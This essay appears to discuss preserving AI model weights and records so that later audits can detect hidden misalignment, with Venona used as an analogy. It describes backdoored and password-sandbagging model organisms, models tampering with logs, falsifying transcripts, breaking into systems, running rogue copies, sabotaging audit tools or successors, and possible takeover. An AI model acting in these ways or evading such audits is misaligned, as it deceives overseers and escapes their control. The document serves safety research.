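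All the models an introspector examines must descend from the same original checkpoint. An AI company may have hundreds of versions of its own model to train an introspector on, but an outside auditor probably won't. Comparing checkpoints also can't reveal a disposition that was already present in the earlier checkpoint.

### Language models that read weights directly

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and edit small networks from a plain list of their weights. Astra correctly identified whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles. It also edited 3.5% of the 171,664 weights in a faulty program for driving a simulated car, after which the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises these results and repeats some of the work with Claude.

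Some of this apparent skill may come from clues outside the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that classify pictures. A network that takes 32 × 32 pictures and has ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos. Opus 5.5 answered "CIFAR-10" both for networks trained on it and for networks trained on pictures of fast food.

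*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra named the game a network played in 12 out of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled, so its answers did depend on the weights. It relied mostly on the first layer, which works almost like a map of where objects appear on the screen. For a network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified all nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. This kind of error matters for audits, which need to establish what a model does.

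Goworek and colleagues then tried an audit. They trained small language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned some so that a certain keyword would make them write gibberish. They showed Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one, and it had to say which was which without running any code.

| Hidden fault | Correct choices by Astra |
|---|---|
| Poison mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 |
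| Poison added at the end of training | 7 of 10 |
| Add-on that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| Add-on with a secret trigger | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, so that result is weak evidence. It would get at least 23 out of 32 right only about 1% of the time, although the researchers reused the same four add-ons. Astra never identified the keyword or described the bad behaviour. Even its perfect score probably came from a side effect of the poisoning, because the gibberish contained rare tokens that had hardly appeared in the clean model's training data.

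In *Computation, not weight access*, one of the clinical networks was trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra, using a calculator, found the affected group in all six attempts. A short script found nearly the same group in under a second, but its designers knew what kind of group to look for. The paper also found that Astra accurately reported small accidental patterns in healthy networks, so an auditor could receive a list of findings that are all true but unimportant.

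A frontier model with a trillion weights is more than 5,000 times the size of the language models in these audits. Researchers have trained specialised readers called Weight Oracles to detect backdoors, but again only in small models.

### What the archive has to contain

The tools need different material:

| Tool | What auditors need |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from labelled texts |
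| Sparse autoencoder | A very large sample of activations |
| J-lens | Weights, with software that can calculate backwards through the model |
| Activation oracle | Weights they can copy and train further |
| Weight comparison | Checkpoints from before and after the training stage |
| Language model that reads weights | Weights, preferably in a form that runs |

If a developer deletes a dangerous model and keeps only some of its activations, auditors can still train probes, and perhaps an autoencoder, but they can't build a J-lens or the usual kind of oracle. Newer tools tend to need the weights, so someone deciding whether to delete a model should take this loss into account.

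### Tests with a planted aim

Nobody knows which real models have hidden aims, so researchers test auditing tools on models they have deliberately given a hidden aim, called model organisms. In an auditing game, one team plants the aim and another tries to find it without being told what it is.

The 2025 game by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a model trained to get high scores from the automated graders that rate AI answers. The model had learned that these graders had biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and it exploited them while hiding that it did so. Four teams looked for this hidden aim, some with access to the model's internals and others with only its outputs. Three of them found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Four teams are too few to measure how much access to internals helped.

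The auditors did much worse in the game run by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. The opposing team trained five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. They classified only one model correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

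The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. One correct example of a test answer was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability. This exposed the model they had missed, but the training also improved some harmless models, so they still got only two of five right. Further training requires access to the weights, so it suits an archive that preserves them. Auditors who only want to know how capable an old model was don't have to decide whether it was hiding its ability.

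*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could see only a model's outputs never detected a planted loyalty unless they knew in advance whom it favoured.

### How much access to internals added

*AuditBench* gives the best measurements because it repeats the same search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, making 56 models in all. Two versions learned from example conversations and two from documents describing the behaviour. Within each pair, one version got a stronger form of training against confessing.

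The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most conditions. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any internals, by removing the usual chat format and having the model continue many opening passages as plain text. Another successful tool made the model write the user's next message. One model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed that it gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools that read internals helped with that model.

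The average effect of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The internal tools helped the agent only on the easiest models and seem to have distracted it on the harder ones. Activation oracles were among the best internal tools, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. A tool that adjusted activations to make the model more honest lowered the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%, because the altered models often confessed to things they hadn't done. The agent was a fairly small model with a limited budget, so a stronger one might use the same tools better.

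The case for keeping weights still holds despite these results, because the best tools had to run the model in ways that ordinary customers often can't. Once a model has been retired, nobody can run it in those ways without its weights.

### The closest thing to a successful retrospective audit

None of these studies exposed hidden misalignment in a retired model that auditors at the time had missed. Anthropic came closest when it applied the J-lens, a 2026 tool, to two models that researchers had built for earlier studies, but the misalignment in both was already known.

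In the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a hidden aim, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 on ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a version without the hidden aim. The logit lens, a simpler method from 2020, found neither word in the misaligned model. This is direct evidence that a newer tool can extract more from the same weights.

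The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Later safety training fixed its behaviour in conversation but not when it worked as a coding agent. Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints on 40 ordinary coding requests. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" hardly ever appeared at the clean checkpoint. They were common after training on documents about cheating, became more common after training on coding, and declined somewhat after the safety training. An archive of only the final weights would have preserved the weaker signal but not the evidence of when it began.

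The researchers, though, counted words they had chosen to match aims they already knew about. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list made up mostly of words like "chat" and "assistant", with a separate list for every layer and token.

### What a positive or negative result means

Suppose that 10% of the models in an archive have concealed aims. A test detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In an archive of 1,000 models, the results would be:

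| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with concealed aims | 80 | 20 |
| 900 models without | 45 | 855 |

The test flags 125 models, of which 80 (64%) have concealed aims. A flag therefore justifies a closer look at a model but isn't enough to conclude that it has concealed aims. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 (2.3%) have concealed aims.

In general, if p is the share of models with concealed aims, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then:

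chance of concealment after a pass = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose the 80% detection rate was measured on planted cases, and the test detects only 20% of real concealment. It would miss 80 of the 100 concealing models, and 935 models would pass in total. The chance that a model that passed is concealing something would be 80 / 935, or 8.6%, only slightly lower than the 10% the auditors started with. For a flagged model, the chance would be 31% instead of 64%.

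Using more tests helps less than one might expect. If a model passed five such weak tests and their errors were independent, the chance of concealment would still be 4.5%. Real tools' errors probably aren't independent, because a model that represents its aim in an unusual way could evade several tools at once.

### Why planted cases may overstate detection

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a model further on a single subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small and readable part of the model, whereas an aim that developed over months of training might be spread more widely. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested how much the planting method matters, and concludes that benchmarks built on such narrow training seem to make interpretability tools look better than they are. The paper's own "integrated" training method often produced models that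 were harder to interpret. Otherwise, no method consistently made models easier or harder to interpret across different behaviours, tools and base models.

The extra training can also damage a model in ways that make it easier to spot. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test case must reliably show the planted behaviour while remaining as capable as the original model. It notes that the results of the 2025 auditing game covered the behaviour but not whether the model's general chat ability or its activations were still normal.

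The auditors also have an unrealistic advantage because they know there is something to find. The AuditBench agent had ten guesses at each model's planted behaviour and knew that every model had one. In a real archive, most models might have nothing to find, and an auditor who always names ten suspicions would wrongly flag all of those models.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their opponents trained models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that learned to underperform by accident might reason about it in its chain of thought, where auditors could read it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

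Auditors can reduce the uncertainty by planting the same behaviour in several copies of the stored model, using a different training method for each, and measuring the detection rate for each copy. They should report the results as a range. If the detection rate is between 20% and 80%, a model that passes the test in the example has a 2.3% to 8.6% chance of hiding something.

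## Whether an archive would reveal misalignment before harm became irreversible

A better audit tool helps only if it exposes a model's hidden aim while people can still act. Venona, the American project to decrypt Soviet messages, led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, but only four years after he had given away the design of the plutonium bomb. Auditors with an AI archive would have some advantages over the Venona codebreakers. But a misaligned AI could interfere with the archive more than any Soviet spy did with Venona, and developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

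### Comparing an AI archive with Venona

Other authors have used the same history for different purposes. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses Venona and Fuchs to examine how human spies might steal from AI projects. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, treats an AI model inside an intelligence agency as a possible insider threat and compares it with Kim Philby and two American officials who spied for Moscow. Neither discusses storing a model's records until somebody can read them. No other published work appears to have compared such an archive with Venona, so the comparison below is a new argument that nobody has yet critiqued.

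A developer can collect records more reliably than the Army could. The Army relied on other organisations for most of its copies and missed hundreds of messages when those copies stopped arriving. A developer owns the machines that produce the records, so most gaps would come from its own choices about what to log and delete.

An auditor's greatest advantage is being able to restore a stored model, put it back in the same situation with one detail changed, and repeat the test hundreds of times. Each new copy starts without any memory of the earlier questions, although it may still identify the situation as a possible test. As Graves points out, an agency can pause, copy and question a model in ways that it never could with a human officer. Gardner misread one telegram because its opening code groups were missing, and he couldn't ask the sender what it meant. The British needed several interviews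 to get a confession from Fuchs, and their interrogator repeatedly let him believe that confessing would save his job.

Rerunning a stored model supplies some of the corroboration that Venona's investigators had to find in personnel files and confessions. Unlike that evidence, the model doesn't become less useful with age, provided somebody has kept the software that runs it.

If a model's weights contain a bad disposition, all of its copies have it, so one discovery can also cover every copy. This isn't true of human spies. Investigators learned nothing about Theodore Hall from identifying Fuchs, although Hall was passing on secrets from the same laboratory. But copies with the same weights can still come to behave differently. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that misalignment may arise well into a model's deployment and spread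 through its long-term memory or through updates to its training. An auditor who tested only the original weights would miss misalignment that arose this way.

The auditors of an AI archive would be much harder to protect from interference than the codebreakers, whose work Weisband and Philby could watch but not control. An AI model may have tampered with its own log, as OpenAI's agents did. Developers already use models to search the transcripts of other copies, and a model could also write the code for the interpretability tool meant to expose it. It could then help train its successor, which might take over the next audit.

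A suspect model can't have sabotaged audit tools finished before it existed, so auditors can limit the risk of sabotage by using some of those. But the point of keeping an archive is to use newer tools.

### What could correspond to the reused pages

Without the duplicated key pages, no later invention could have recovered the text of the Soviet telegrams.

Unlike a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a stored model doesn't have perfect secrecy. Its weights and inputs determine what it computes, so whatever makes it misbehave must be in them somewhere. An auditor who has both is roughly like a codebreaker who can decrypt a message but can't understand the language it's written in.

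Even if an archive contains evidence of misalignment, auditors might be unable to find it in practice. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains a particular sequence of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 such sequences, so an auditor testing a billion a second would need about 600 billion years to try them all. The auditor would instead have to find the trigger by examining the weights, which nobody can yet do reliably in a large model.

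Three kinds of error might help auditors in the way that the duplicated pages helped the codebreakers.

The closest mathematical parallel to codebreaking is subtracting one saved checkpoint from another, which cancels everything they share, much as subtracting two telegrams encrypted with the same key cancelled the key. A codebreaker could then test a guess about one telegram against the other, but an auditor has no second message to test a guess about the difference between two checkpoints.

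A second possibility is that a clumsy early model might reveal what a later one hides, just as Hallock's discovery depended on the earlier trade messages. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect such models in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Developers constantly train models to do impressive work, so training should weed out any model that hides its abilities and waits. Models that can do slightly less impressive things should appear before one that can do something catastrophic. This is a good argument about abilities, but a model could show all of its abilities and still hide its goals.

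The last possibility is that a model is careless in its chain of thought. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about falsifying their transcripts, even though they believed a scorer would read them. A more careful model wouldn't write about it.

A misaligned model may not make any of these errors. If developers penalise the errors they notice, training may remove the ones auditors depend on. Nobody ever read the GRU's separate Washington cipher, and an archive could likewise contain a misaligned model that auditors never expose.

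### The timing condition

An archive can prevent an irreversible harm only if:

tool delay + search + attribution + decision < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Response time is counted from the harmful act. It includes the tool delay (the wait until somebody can read the record), the search for the relevant part, the attribution of who or what was responsible and why, and the decision on how to act on the finding. Some of these stages can overlap, which shortens the total.

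Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to his courier in June 1945. Gardner first read a message about the Manhattan Project about 18 months later. Investigators took another two and a half years to identify Fuchs and about six more months to get a confession, roughly four and a half years in total.

Whether this was fast enough depends on the harm. If the harm was the theft of the design, the investigators were too late from the first day. If it was the Soviet test of August 1949, they had about four years and two months, and his confession came a few months too late. They were in time only to stop him from passing on later secrets.

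AI developers found the incidents of 2026 much faster. In late July, Anthropic discovered break-ins that dated back to April, and in August it found one from January. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face incident before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

These cases had almost no tool delay, because the evidence was in plain text. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look, so nearly all of the three months passed before anyone looked. A developer that searches its archive every week could avoid most of that delay. Working out the motives took Anthropic longer, almost seven weeks.

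If a hidden aim left no trace in the text, the wait for a tool that can detect it could be longer than all the other stages combined. Anthropic tried the J-lens on a model with a planted aim, and the tool arrived roughly a year after that model. This is the best available guide to the delay, but nobody knows how long it would be for a real hidden aim.

For some harms, reviewing an archive even a week later is too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days and compromised credentials on four other platforms. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that companies at least log all their internal AI use and review it afterwards, and predicts that they will soon also need real-time controls to intervene in the most urgent cases. An archive can't replace those controls, but it can help with slower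 harms and with whatever the controls miss.

### How much AI changes during the delay

One way to compare these delays is by how much AI advances during each. The usual measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. If that length doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a delay of L months.

UK AISI's 2026 estimate of the doubling time was a little over four months. The table also shows a faster and a slower rate.

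| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.05 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Seven months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 5 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| Four and a half years | 210 times | 11,600 times | 262,000 times |

At the middle rate, the length of task a model can do would double 13.5 times in the time it took to catch Fuchs. If a model could do an hour's work at the start, its successors could do almost six years' work by the end. The trend may well not last that long, but even at the slowest rate in the table, auditors working at Venona's speed would be studying a model very unlike the ones in use. A three-month delay covers less than one doubling, so their findings would probably still apply to current models.

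These figures measure change rather than danger. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* suggests danger might stay near zero while capability rises steadily, then climb once capability passes a threshold. In the commenter's example, AI starts 50 units below the threshold and gains one unit a month. If the commenter is right, an enormous advance in the early years could be harmless, while a small one just before the threshold could be disastrous.

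The delay then matters because AI might cross the threshold before auditors report. Suppose the crossing is equally likely to come in any month of the next ten years. For a harmful act today, the chance that the crossing comes before auditors report it is 2.5% (3/120) with a three-month delay, 10% with a one-year delay, and 45% with a delay of four and a half years. Someone who expects the crossing within two years would put the chance at 12.5% for a three-month delay and 50% for a one-year delay, and would expect an audit at Venona's speed to come too late.

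### What a late finding could still repair

If an archive reveals a theft late, the owner can still change a stolen password but can't make the thief forget a stolen design. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the plutonium bomb design from two separate sources. The second source reassured Moscow that the first wasn't FBI disinformation. By the time Klaus Fuchs, one of the sources, confessed, Soviet scientists had already copied the design. In the essay's assessment, they would have built a bomb within a few years anyway, so the theft mainly saved them time. A thief could likewise keep using stolen model weights after the owner found out. An archive could still show the owner exactly what was taken, so that the owner stopped relying on it being secret.

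Wiblin, an interviewer who covers AI risk, discusses a 2026 METR report which concluded that AI models inside the companies that build them now have the means, motive and opportunity to pursue their own goals through small rogue deployments (copies running outside the developer's control). While the copies remain on the developer's machines, even a late finding is very useful, because the developer can search its servers, shut the copies down and experiment on the stored model to learn how they hide. Finding and shutting down the copies becomes harder if they reach other people's computers and multiply. If their number doubled every month, one copy would become 8 in three months and about 4,000 in a year. Investigators could still use the stored model to predict what the copies would do, but they could never be sure they had deleted them all.

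If a misaligned model sabotaged the training of its successor, the developer could retrain the successor from an earlier checkpoint. The developer would need records of everything the old model had contributed, including code, training data and safety research, and would have to decide which later models to distrust. This would take months and a great deal of money, but the damage would be reversible. Decisions that other people had based on the model's work would be harder to undo. Graves notes that a company can patch a faulty model but can't recall an intelligence estimate that the model helped to write. Repair becomes impossible if the successor gains enough control to prevent its own replacement.

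Once humans have lost authority to AI, no discovery in an archive can repair the harm, because people would need that authority to act on what they found. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. In that case, auditors would have to uncover the AI's aim before the coup.

People could also lose control gradually. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, quotes an older piece by Christiano in which society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or a low rate of reported crime. Human control weakens without any single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. No one transcript would contain the evidence. An archive covering many years might help people see the trend, for example by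 showing how often officials overruled an AI system's advice, but they would have to look while they could still reverse the trend.

### The case for survivable warnings

Christiano expects smaller, instructive failures to come before any catastrophic one. He agrees that people must get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have small-scale examples of alignment failures, and they have standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, so they can tell whether they are making progress.

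He also expects AI to improve itself gradually, by doing research much as people do. AI that can double the pace of AI research should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He thinks that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it, so people could benefit from AI's help without trusting it completely.

An archive would be very valuable in such a world. It would contain many flawed models, each only a little weaker than the next, and auditors would have time to apply what they learned from one model to others. The harms they found early, such as stolen passwords or small rogue deployments, would be serious but survivable.

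Despite his optimism, Christiano expects the world to become unrecognisable within years of AI's first large effects, rather than decades, and sees a real chance that it will take only months. He thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

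Christiano may also have become less confident in a slow takeoff, a relatively gradual transition to very powerful AI in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which leaves about two in three for a slow one. In the 2026 discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a commenter who had recently spoken to him said that he now gave a slow takeoff only a 40% chance, though this figure is second-hand. Even in a fast takeoff by this definition, people might have years to react.

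### The case that the first critical failure ends learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the opposing case in *AGI Ruin*. Scientists normally solve hard problems by trying repeatedly over many years, but he argues that the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI kills everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He accepts that people can first gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but objects that it may not be about the right problems.

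He argues that many alignment problems won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. One example is a model that changes its behaviour to look more aligned and deceive its programmers. If that problem naturally appears about midway through the sequence, around half of the problems will appear only after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, but they would have to predict all of the dangerous ones, recreate each in the right form, and find solutions that still worked in a much more capable system.

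Auditors can safely study only models that did not cause a catastrophe, which is a deeper problem for the archive than any delay. Even with a perfect tool, they might correctly find that none of the stored models planned to seize power. The reason might be that none had ever had a realistic chance to do so, which the next model might have.

Wentworth's argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. He thinks people survive if they can see problems and fix them by trial and error, so he concentrates on how this can fail. In one example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages. The programmers stop the software from reporting its errors, and customers have just as much trouble as before. Wentworth believes that training AI on human approval similarly fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

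An archive helps when training hides a problem, because a later tool may find it. It also helps in another of Wentworth's cases, where people don't think to ask the right question. He imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use, and nobody asks whether it could become a bomb until the plans have spread across the internet. Old transcripts would let people ask that question later, but it would be too late to withdraw the plans. His real example of a slow harm is leaded petrol, whose damage took decades of large-scale use to appear and could not have been shown by any short laboratory test.

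A commenter replied that Wentworth had wrongly treated trial and error as something that either works or fails. If it can work to varying degrees, a partly effective method may be enough for people to survive. This is the best answer to the objection that an archive is useless because it can't stop the worst case. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether people could start with a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully improve it until it fully accepts correction, but it calls an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind reckless and likely to fail.

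The two sides disagree mainly about whether findings from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. So far, models have improved in steps small enough for some lessons to carry over. For example, Anthropic could check later models for Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that it was attacking real systems. But all of this evidence comes from models that could not have taken over, so it can't show whether Yudkowsky is right about models that could.

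### Whether audit tools can keep up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI as a whole is ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly, so interpretability has to move fast to mature in time to matter. AI models could help by building interpretability tools.

In the 2026 discussion, one commenter claims that AI systems have already produced stronger published results in safety research than in making AI more capable, and cites *Claudini*, a project in which AI discovered new ways to attack language models' defences. The commenter explains that safety experiments often need less computing power, so an AI researcher can make more attempts for the same cost. The reply was that such results aren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligent system. Models improve fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming, but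 a computer can't check an answer about whether a model has a hidden aim.

Another commenter argues that confidence in the alignment of Anthropic's models is falling because much of it rests on evidence that the models can't hide misalignment, and that evidence weakens as the models improve.

One sign of progress is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Graves describes as translating some of a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic reported a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation showed it considering how to avoid detection. The tool revealed this in a current model rather than years later. Graves cautions that it doesn't read a model's mind or solve interpretability.

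Auditors could eventually understand every archived model and still be falling behind the models in use, because a stored model stops improving while audit tools continue to. Suppose that tools become twice as good every six months and new models become twice as good at concealment every four. After three years, the tools would be 64 times better and new models 512 times better at concealment. Auditors would be 64 times better off against a model stored at the start, but eight times worse off against the newest models. Nobody has measured either rate, and a single number can't really describe skill at concealment.

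Findings about old models would be most useful if they revealed something about how a developer trains its models. If auditors traced a hidden aim in a 2026 model to a particular kind of training, the developer could check whether it still used that training, even if it couldn't interpret its newest model. None of this would help if the AI building the audit tools shared the hidden aim, because building the tools faster would only mislead auditors sooner.

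### Whether findings lead to action

The pauses of 2026 show that companies can act quickly. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. In August, it wrote that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

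OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

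These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are real evidence that findings can lead to action. But these findings were unusually hard to dispute, because the models had broken into or probed real systems, or had overstepped their limits in the company's own tests. No company has yet had to decide what to do about a hidden aim that appeared only in a model's activations. Warnings also didn't always lead to a pause. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the earlier ExploitGym run in June.

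The blog Cold Takes describes futures in which people test AI systems and react to the early problems but still end up with a world run by misaligned AI, partly because safety is hard to measure and partly because companies have strong incentives to keep going. In 2019, Christiano thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and he became less confident after COVID.

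A pause by one company also helps for only a limited time. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A finding therefore has to reach other developers and governments in a form they can check, rather than being kept secret as Venona's were.

Uncertain findings will make these decisions harder. With the weaker of the two tests in the earlier example, a flagged model had only a 31% chance of having a concealed aim. If a pause costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, and the chance that the finding is right is p, the pause is worthwhile when:

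p × H > C

At 31%, a pause is justified if the harm would be at least about 3.2 times as large as the cost of the pause. A permanent loss of human control would meet that threshold for almost any pause. But the company pays for the pause, while everyone would suffer the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses may decide to continue.

Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance what they will do at each level of evidence. A weak flag might be enough for them to stop a model from working on its successor or on audit tools. This restriction would cost them much less than withdrawing the model from customers, and it would give auditors time to run the stored copy and find out whether the flag was right.
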